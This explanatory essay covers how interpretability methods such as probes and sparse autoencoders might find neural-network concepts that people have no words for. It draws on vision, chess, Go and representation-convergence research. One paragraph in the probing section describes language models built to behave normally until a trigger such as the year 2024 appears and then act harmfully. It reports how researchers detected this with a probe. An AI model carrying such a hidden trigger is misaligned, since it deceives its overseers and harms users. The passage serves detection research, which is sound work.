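# Finding concepts in neural networks that people have no words for

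## Looking for named concepts and listing unnamed ones

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers choose the training procedure, but the weights are learned from data, so nobody specifies in advance which patterns the network will rely on. Interpretability research tries to identify those patterns after training. Much of it deals with concepts, meaning ways of grouping inputs that carry over to new cases, such as "photographs with a dog in them" or "sentences in French". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may lack any natural human description. They add that most research has gone into concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain "underexplored".

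Whether researchers can find a concept without a name depends first of all on the kind of search they run.

### Activations and neurons

A network processes an input in a series of steps, or layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer. Photographs of a spaniel and a fire engine produce different lists. A separate unit, called a neuron, computes each number in the list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so each word or piece of a word produces 512 numbers there.

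The obvious way to read such a layer is to go through its neurons one at a time and note what each responds to. Sometimes this works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 for curves at a particular angle, and one for dog heads seen from any side. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

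The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out on small artificial networks. A layer can store more patterns than it has neurons if each pattern occurs only rarely, because two patterns that share neurons seldom appear in the same input and so seldom interfere. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons also become polysemantic when the patterns do not overlap at all but lie at an angle to the neurons.

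Bricken and colleagues give a still simpler case. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it receives four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (prediction error) of about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

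Whatever the cause, a concept often matches a combination of neurons. Such a combination is called a direction. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed weight, which can be negative, and adds the results to get a single number for each input. A list of 512 numbers has infinitely many directions, so an investigator needs a way to choose among them. The oldest way is to use labels.

### Searching with a label

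Suppose a packing house sorts apples with a camera and a neural network, and the manager wants to know whether the network registers bruises. She can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations and human labels to detect a chosen concept. She collects photographs of bruised and sound apples, labels each by hand, runs them all through the network, and saves the activations at one layer. She fits the probe on most of these activations. For a linear probe, this means finding one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum is high for bruised apples and low for sound ones. She then counts how often the probe is right on the remaining photographs. If it does much better than guessing, the activations at that layer contain information about bruises, and the weights give her a direction for bruises.

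Suppose the network has also learned to detect a faint mottling of the skin that appears a week before rot and that no grower has ever noticed. The manager's photographs may well show it, but she cannot sort them into mottled and unmottled because she does not know about the mottling. Without those two groups, she cannot fit a probe for it. If she stored the apples, she could label each photograph by whether the apple rotted within a week, and a probe fitted to those labels might work. But it would be a probe for rot, a concept she already had, and she would still not know about the mottling.

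In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying layers. They found that the deeper the layer, the more easily a linear classifier separates the classes. Other researchers had begun classifying activations in much the same way a year earlier. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe a closely related method, the concept activation vector, in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). The user supplies examples with and without the concept, a linear classifier separates their activations, and the vector perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept.

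Probes can also be used to look for truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran statements labeled true or false through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. A classifier using the activations at layer 12 distinguished unambiguous truths from lies in the test set with 94% accuracy. So when such a model gives a wrong answer, it doesn't always lack the information. Its later layers may produce something false even though its early and middle layers separate true from false.

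Barez and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with a high score. The probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with the label, as word frequency goes along with part of speech, and later layers may never use the information the probe has found. Shi and colleagues describe a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who located single neurons that detect French text in language models of several sizes. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can detect French without mattering much to what the larger model does. A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the probe may be too crude for the form in which the network stores it.

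The need for a label is a separate problem, and researchers can partly avoid it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in their input, and then do something harmful. The researchers averaged the activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and used the difference between the averages as their direction. Their examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the direction still ranked triggered inputs above normal ones with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%.

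So the label need not match the target exactly, but the researchers did have to suspect danger and ask about it. They attribute the result to the two kinds of input producing activations so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. There is no reason to expect every unnoticed concept to produce such a large difference.

Investigators can also test whether a list of named concepts is long enough. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy above chance can be recovered from the named concepts alone. They illustrate it with a model that computes whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no properties hold. The score is 1 when every property is on the list but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the missing property can always change the answer. A low score therefore shows that the list is incomplete, but not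 which concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues suggest that users label more concepts that might be relevant.

### Searching without one

In an unsupervised search, the investigator gives the method activations without labels. The method returns groups or directions, and someone then has to work out what they represent.

Clustering is the easiest such method to picture. An algorithm receives the activations for ten thousand apple photographs, groups the photographs whose activations are similar, and labels each group with only a number. Someone then looks for what the photographs in group 9 have in common, which may be bruises, the mottling, or the poor lighting on the evening shift. Ordinary clustering also puts each input in only one group, which is awkward for an apple that is both bruised and underripe.

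A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids that restriction. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few features from a large set, which it learns at the same time. Each feature has a direction among the activations and a strength on every input, which is zero for most inputs. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain that sparsity makes sense because a large collection of texts or images may span very many concepts, but a single sentence or picture contains only a handful. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail.

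The features have no names when they are learned. To interpret one, a researcher looks for what the inputs on which it is strong have in common. For some early features, this was as plain as "Arabic text". No one can do this by hand for a hundred thousand features, so researchers usually give a language model texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and have it write a description. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent" for what an SAE learns, because it has not yet been established whether a learned unit matches anything the network itself uses.

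Peng and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of search by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input in a task such as "Does this text mention dogs?" and an output in a task such as "What concepts predict engagement with news headlines?" They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is as familiar as surprise. Most of what an unsupervised search returns could be of this sort, so an unfamiliar result does not prove that people lack the concept.

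An example from InceptionV1 falls somewhere in between. Olah and colleagues went through the network's neurons without a list of expected concepts and found a family that responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other. These neurons seem to help the network locate the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not anticipated them and found them confusing at first. They named them high-low frequency detectors. Probably no one would have assembled labelled photographs of this pattern in advance, but the researchers could describe it in a single sentence once they had seen it.

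### Models as a source of knowledge

Missing a concept matters little in a network that grades apples. It matters more in a model trained on more text, protein sequences or chess games than any person could study, because the model may respond to regularities that nobody has recorded. A list of labels can include only the concepts its compilers know. In a related point about safety, Barez and colleagues suggest that when the concern is a failure no one has foreseen, methods that discover features may be more useful than methods that require the concepts at the outset.

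Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, proposed using such models as instruments for learning about the world. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) explained that people would train a model only to predict, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use the findings to decide what to do. The post compares this to an interface that gives access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, rather than just its translations. Olah, who called the post a pretty accurate description of his views, doubted that such a "microscope AI" could compete with systems that act on their own.

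He also guessed that concepts inside models become clearer as the models improve, up to roughly human-level performance, and that beyond that point they stay crisp but become "alien". Image classifiers gave him evidence for the first part, since InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, but the second part was conjecture.

If he was right, the search is only the first step, because it yields only a direction, a list of activation strengths and a set of inputs. Someone then has to compare the feature with concepts specialists already have names for, because a pattern can look strange merely to a person who does not know the subject. If the feature is unfamiliar, someone has to name it, or at least describe it well enough that others can predict when it will be active. They also have to present it in a form people can use, since a person may be able to repeat a description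 and still fail to spot the next case.

The remaining task is to check the description. Bricken and colleagues want an account of how altering the feature changes later layers, and it should agree with the description of when the feature is active. For the curve neurons in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues used seven different checks, including drawing artificial curves at many angles and building a replacement detector with hand-set weights. They think the same checks work for high-low frequency detectors, with some adjustment. Several of the checks need a description first, because drawing test images of a pattern requires some idea of what the pattern is.

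## What it means for a concept to be absent from human vocabulary

No grower in the packing-house example had noticed the mottling on the apples, but a grower told about "a faint mottling of the skin" would know what to look for. Other patterns might take a paragraph to describe or be impossible to describe, and people might be unable to learn some of them. Researchers call patterns across this whole range "unknown", "novel" or "alien". Each of these words can stand for at least six different claims, and each claim needs its own test.

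### Six senses of absence

The weakest claim is that one investigator did not have the concept in mind beforehand. She can test this by listing everything she expects to find and comparing the list with the results. Peng and colleagues mean only this when they call a concept unknown. In practice they identify each concept with a description in ordinary language, so they count a feature that nobody can describe as a feature without an interpretation, not as an unknown concept. Their case for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts could therefore be sound even if no SAE ever found a concept that people lack.

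A concept can also be missing from a catalogue, an existing list of human concepts with which researchers compare what they find. Researchers test for this by searching the list, so the result depends on who compiled it and why. For example, ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with a list of 1,000 categories, and the list doesn't include "baby", even though people have that concept. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, found that a network trained without labels had grouped photographs of babies together. The most common ImageNet label in that group was "bassinet".

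Some concepts have a word in one language and not in another. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. English speakers need a phrase for either. The test of such a phrase is whether people can use it to pick out new cases. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a description, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They object that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to explain the idea every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

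In other cases the parts are all familiar and only the connection between them is new. Growers know what a bruise is and what a cold May is. If a network's activations led them to discover that apples bruise more easily after a cold May, they would have learned something without needing a new word. To test such a claim, researchers have to show that specialists know each part and that none of them had already made the connection. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied a chess program that learned to play without human knowledge of the game. They report that the concepts they extracted often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that depart from traditional principles.

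These chess concepts are also hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one of them roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. People may be able to learn a concept from examples even if nobody can write a description that works as well. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across the street, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. A test would need one group to learn from examples and another to learn from the best description anyone has written. The results would support the claim if the first group did well and the second did badly.

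The strongest claim is that people cannot learn the concept at all. The network would sort new cases consistently, while people would keep guessing no matter how much they were taught. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a model get them wrong, are a likely case. They expect that people will remain unable to reason about these inputs. A failed lesson is weak evidence for such a claim, because people who learn nothing from ten examples may learn from a thousand, or from a better teacher.

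### Measuring learnability and describability

Before 2020, researchers who wanted to know whether a group of images made sense to people usually showed them the group and asked them to name it. This produced opinions but no way to check whether a name was accurate. Laina and colleagues instead used two tasks with right answers.

In the learnability task, a participant sees ten images from a group that a network has formed, then chooses which of two more images belongs to the group. The other is a random image from outside it. The participant never has to say what the group is. The describability task uses the same pairs, but a short description replaces the ten images. Guessing gives a score of 50% in both tasks.

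The groups came from two networks trained on unlabeled photographs. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 groups as it learns. MoCo only turns each image into a list of numbers, so the researchers ran a clustering algorithm on those lists to get 3,000 groups. They gave each group a purity score, which is 1 if all its images share one ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. They took ten groups per network from each of seven purity ranges, made 20 tasks for each group, and had three people answer each task. In all, 25,829 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered about 12,000 tasks. In the describability task, people could answer only one question a day about the same group, because they might otherwise have learned the group from the questions.

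The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the groups.

| Groups | Ten example images | Description by a person | Description by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| SeLa, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| MoCo, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| ImageNet categories | 99.0 | 95.6 (category name) | not tested |

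People learned groups of middling purity almost perfectly, even though these groups don't match any single ImageNet label. A poor match with a set of labels is therefore little evidence that people cannot grasp a group. The groups weren't arbitrary either. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, the SeLa and MoCo groupings scored 44.0 against each other, but only 40.7 and 37.3 against ImageNet's categories. Both methods sorted the same photographs, which may explain some of the agreement.

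Even ordinary words did slightly worse than ten pictures. The experiment's ImageNet categories included "admiral", a kind of butterfly, and a participant who saw only the word may well have looked for a naval officer.

In the least pure groups, the two measures differ, and the direction depends on the model. For SeLa, a written description beat the examples by about 12 points. Many of the least pure groups consisted of blurry or grainy photographs, and the phrase "low quality photo" makes that common property explicit, which ten bad photographs of different things do not. For MoCo, the examples beat the human descriptions by more than 11 points. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case.

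The MoCo result suggests that people can learn some concepts they can't describe. But part of the gap probably came from the people who wrote the descriptions, because the software's descriptions of the same groups scored somewhat higher than theirs, at 83.7%. A low describability score applies only to the description tested, and someone may write a better one.

The software mislabeled some groups that English can easily describe. It produced "tennis ball" for a group whose common property was apparently a felt texture, and "cup of coffee" for a group of black circles. Laina and colleagues attribute these errors to the captions such software learns from, which name objects but seldom mention textures or patterns.

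The high learnability scores also depended on the wrong image being easy to rule out. When it came from the most similar other group, the average scores fell to between 55% and 75%. The networks had formed three times as many groups as ImageNet has categories, and neighbouring groups often showed much the same thing. So participants had usually learned a group's general theme but not its exact boundary.

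These scores all come from networks and captioning software from 2020 or earlier, and current models would probably describe the groups better. Both tasks are still usable. Laina and colleagues define a group as all the inputs for which some yes-or-no function returns yes, so a researcher can turn an SAE feature into a group by setting a threshold on its activation. The inputs can be texts or chess positions instead of images.

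Peng and colleagues describe an automated test, similar to the describability task, that researchers now use on SAE features. A language model reads a feature's description and marks the texts that fit it, and the researchers compare those marks with how strongly the feature actually activates on each text. This is much cheaper than paying thousands of participants. But without a learnability task as well, researchers can't tell whether a low score means that the concept is hard to describe or that the feature has no concept behind it.

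### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, presented a diagram contrasting human and machine concepts in a 2022 talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described one space of things that people can represent and another of things that machines can represent, which only partly overlap. She wanted researchers to enlarge the overlap by developing a language between people and machines. This language would probably not resemble any human language, and different tasks might need different languages.

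Schut and colleagues, including Kim, draw the human and machine spaces as overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap contains what both have, H minus M contains what only people have, and M minus H contains what only machines have. They call H the human "vocabulary", but it covers much more than words, including concepts, knowledge and the abilities that depend on them.

On this definition, a concept that merely surprised the investigator or is missing only from a catalogue belongs in the overlap. A concept can also belong there without having a single word for it, since an English speaker can know what *gezelligheid* is like. Schut and colleagues explicitly include new connections between familiar concepts in M minus H. A concept that people can learn but not describe belongs in M minus H only until somebody learns it. The way a friend walks was never in M minus H, because people already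 recognize it even if they can't describe it. If machines have concepts that people cannot learn, those concepts will stay in M minus H permanently.

Human and machine concepts are not as sharply divided as two circles suggest. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ between them. A network's notion of sentiment, for instance, is not quite the human one. It is also hard to say what H contains, because no one person knows everything that people know. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because players have built up their knowledge of the game over a long period, which gives a fairly well-defined estimate of H. H would be harder to estimate in most other subjects.

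### Move 37 and two plainer cases

Kim's example of something in M minus H was a move in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to enclose more of it than their opponent. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as the 37th move of their second game, and it surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human player making that move.

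The move was therefore unexpected, and probably very rare in records of human games, the closest thing Go has to a catalogue. It also has no name except its number. None of this shows that people cannot understand it.

The other tests need a concept that carries over to other positions, and a move is only a single case. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that led to the move, and regard the concept behind it as "yet to be understood", but there may not be one. Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman ability can come from sheer computing power, as well as from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. AlphaGo relied on extensive search, as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes. If the search simply found that the move worked, then M contained no concept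 that people lacked. If there was a concept, someone would have to isolate it before anyone could tell whether it was a new combination of familiar ideas, or whether people could learn it.

There is better evidence that people have learned from Go programs in general. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research in which the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly level until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The effect on openings was smaller. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and found that AI had caused only a modest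 and short-lived disruption. That analysis does not cover move 37, which comes far later in a game.

Kim said in her talk that move 37 had expanded the knowledge of Go players. That can be true even if Hewitt and colleagues are right that the concept is not yet understood, because players can learn that a move works, and copy it, without knowing why it works. To show that players had learned the concept, researchers would need to test them on new positions where the same idea applies, much as the learnability task uses new images.

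Suppose a network trained on proteins has a feature for a well-known structural motif, and the feature is active on a protein whose database entry doesn't mention the motif. If the motif is really there, the database entry is missing a label. Biologists may have learned a new fact about this protein, but they already had the concept and a word for it.

Suppose a diagnostic model detects a disease using a blood measurement that laboratories have made for decades, but that no doctor has ever used to detect that disease. The measurement has a name and doctors know how to read it, so only its connection with the disease is new. Under Schut and colleagues' definition, that is enough to put the finding in M minus H. Doctors would still need evidence that the connection holds, but they wouldn't need a new word or have to learn to recognise anything unfamiliar.

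## The argument that models hold concepts people lack

The protein model and the diagnostic model in the last two examples are imaginary. Anyone who claims that real networks hold concepts people lack, and that people could learn from them, has to defend four premises:

1. Models pick up regularities that people have missed.
2. They represent some of these regularities as reusable units.
3. A method can isolate those units.
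4. People can come to grasp at least some of them.

If the first two are true, networks hold such concepts whether or not anyone finds one. The other two determine whether people can find them and learn from them.

### What each premise needs

Researchers who claim that a network has found a regularity specialists missed need to show that it predicts new cases accurately from information the specialists also had. For example, if a network can use photographs of produce that experienced graders pass as sound to predict which items will rot the following week, the photographs contain something the graders miss. Winning at chess or Go is weaker evidence, because a program can win through sheer computing power.

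Good predictions don't show that the network has a single unit for the regularity. It might add up thousands of faint cues, with different ones for each variety of apple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can detect it. Second, the network must use this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, researchers must be able to make the network mistake one case for another. If they copy the relevant activations from a mottled apple into a run on a sound one, the network should predict rot. When nobody has named the property, researchers have to run these tests on the candidate feature itself and check that it has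 the same function across varied inputs.

Isolating the unit depends on the method's assumptions. An SAE assumes that only a few features are active at once and that each has a direction. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, some versions also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important. If the network stores the mottling in a form that breaks these assumptions, the SAE may return fragments of it or miss it altogether, and the dictionary could still look just as tidy.

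Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" for machine concepts that affect a network's behaviour but that people cannot understand, even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and leave the class to be defined later. The fourth premise needs only a few machine concepts that people have demonstrably learned. The AlphaZero study tried to teach some to grandmasters.

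### Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's case

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They illustrate it with move 37 but don't try to prove it. They recommend treating interpretability as a communication problem and coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn.

Much of Hewitt and colleagues' case concerns the right level of abstraction. Researchers can already list every calculation a network performs, but they still don't understand the network. At the other extreme, they could say that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position, which is informative but too vague to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. Successful words fall between these extremes. Nobody needs a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, because nobody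 would use it twice, and a language has room for only a few words as broad as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues accept that no single level is right for every purpose. They expect useful words to survive because people keep finding uses for them, as happened with "doomscroll" and "vibe".

Hewitt and colleagues also worry about confirmation bias. Researchers enjoy finding humanlike things inside networks, and a familiar label makes a loose resemblance look like a match. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rename its concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They also ask why, if researchers had found a high-level concept of safety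 inside models, the safety teams at leading laboratories weren't using it alongside their training data or in place of it. That is suggestive at most, since a team may ignore a sound finding because it is expensive or awkward to apply.

Giving a feature a new word protects against only one kind of bias. A researcher who hopes to find an alien concept can mistake a feature for one when it is just noisy or when a specialist would recognise it at once. The new word then makes the mistake harder to notice.

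Hewitt and colleagues use an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky to consider whether people can learn these concepts. Vygotsky described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with help. A new word is useful if its concept lies in that zone. Whether it does depends on the learner, so a concept beyond most chess players may be within reach of a world champion.

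### The convergence view

The first premise would be doubtful if capable minds all ended up with much the same concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to this for neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They think that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

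The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the test compares the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly with the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the image's caption. The score is the average fraction of those ten images whose captions are also among the ten, so 1 means a complete match. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also had representations more similar to one another's.

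Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also analyse an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption. If a network learns which observations occur close together, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* is log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))], plus a constant. The ratio compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If each occurs in 1% of cases and they occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Replacing each event with its image or its caption leaves these frequencies unchanged, so the vision and language models arrive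 at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover real images, which have many possible captions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are natural abstractions, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth (2021) uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, the pressure on the wall of a gas tank depends on the gas's temperature and density, and hardly at all on where each molecule is. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format.

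Even if both hypotheses are true, people may lack concepts that networks have. Every fruit-grading network could converge on the mottling without growers noticing it. In the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may likewise lack abstractions a machine will find first. Another commenter agrees that minds don't all use the same abstractions, since a tribe on an equatorial island would have no use for snow, but claims only that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two people who both have a concept of snow have the same one rather than two almost identical ones. If that is right, it helps the argument for unfamiliar concepts, because a learner would need relatively few examples to tell which concept a teacher meant.

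Another reader doubts that even people converge on the same concepts, and gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a reference island off to one side of their route and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the island for an emergency shelter, although it was sometimes imaginary. Both groups had the same kind of brain and knew about the same sea, but they had learned to cross it with different tools.

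The convergence view therefore threatens the first premise only if people already have the concepts on which networks converge. Huh and colleagues mention that general-purpose models might stay close to human concepts because researchers often design them to imitate human reasoning. But they limit their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, and name protein-structure prediction as a narrow task where effective representations might be detached from the rest of reality. Researchers have looked hardest for unfamiliar concepts in models of proteins, genomes and chess.

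### Tests of convergence

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why large networks can look more alike than they are. When each activation contains many numbers and the sample is small, several common similarity measures give scores well above zero for random data. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer network involves 768 pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

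They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images, and repeating the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. They turn the real score *s* into (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.14.

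Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One standard measure, which compares the overall layout of the activations, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the measure based on lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and they regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

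Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the lists of neighbours are coarse when there are only 1,024 items. The ten nearest items are about 1% of the collection, and two models may have the same poor match because there is nothing better. With millions of images, both models can find good matches that differ from each other, such as a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

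For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models were much more stable as the collection grew. The agreement between vision and language also persisted when Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists to keep them at 1% of the collection. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Lengthening the captions to about 100 to 250 words narrowed the gap, but further detail made little difference.

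Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models are converging ["overwhelming"](S2) but finds no consensus on what they are converging to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement comes from chance correlations, which multiply as the number of possible correlations grows.

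These experiments compare networks with each other, not with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the prediction that larger and more capable models should match brain activity more closely if brains share the representation on which models converge. Even if they matched closely, people could still lack some of the models' concepts, because a brain may respond to a pattern that the person can't pick out or use. Koepke and colleagues' result suggests looking for such concepts in fine distinctions within familiar categories, although a different arrangement of neighbours is not enough to establish a reusable unit.

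Hewitt and colleagues argue against a related view, which they call automatic convergence: that the gap between people and machines will close as models grow, just as it narrowed while models went from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code. They reply that the gap could narrow only while machines were catching up with people. They expect it to widen once machines do things that people cannot, as AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold do. They also point out that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and nobody can explain why. The argument about superhuman systems is stronger, since an erratic response may be an error with no concept behind it, but that argument still depends on showing that the superhuman ability comes from concepts.

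### Whether existing words are enough

Someone could accept all this and still deny that people need new words, because existing words can be combined to describe a new concept. For example, "faint mottling that appears a week before rot" uses only ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this argument but raise the same objection as with the word "house".

Descriptions get longer quickly when concepts depend on one another. Suppose it takes ten words to explain a new concept, three of which are names for other new concepts. Without those names, the speaker has to replace each one with a ten-word explanation, and the description grows to 37 words. If each of those explanations contains three more new names that the speaker also has to replace, it grows to 118.

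This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that existing language can't express the concept. Being able to describe a concept also doesn't show that people had it all along, since discoverers usually explain their discoveries in words their audience already knows. The position also includes the claim that people can't understand what they can't describe. Participants learned some image groups better from examples than from written descriptions, which counts against that claim.

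### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether anyone can make sense of a wholly alien way of thinking. He treated having a conceptual scheme as having a language. Two languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other, so two schemes differ only if translation fails.

Davidson first considers a total failure of translation. The alien language would have to contain many true sentences, none of which we could translate. He replies that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we could not say what would make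 an alien sentence true, and we would have little reason to regard the noises or marks as a language.

When translation fails only in part, some of the language can still be translated. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, which we can do only by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. Some differences will remain, but there is no sharp line between a different concept and a different opinion. Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word "yawl" differently.

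Davidson's argument therefore counts against the idea that people might be unable to understand any of a network's concepts. It doesn't rule out individual concepts that people lack, which they can identify using the many concepts they share with the network. The Polynesian reference island, for example, puzzled anthropologists, but it can be explained in terms of islands, stars and voyages.

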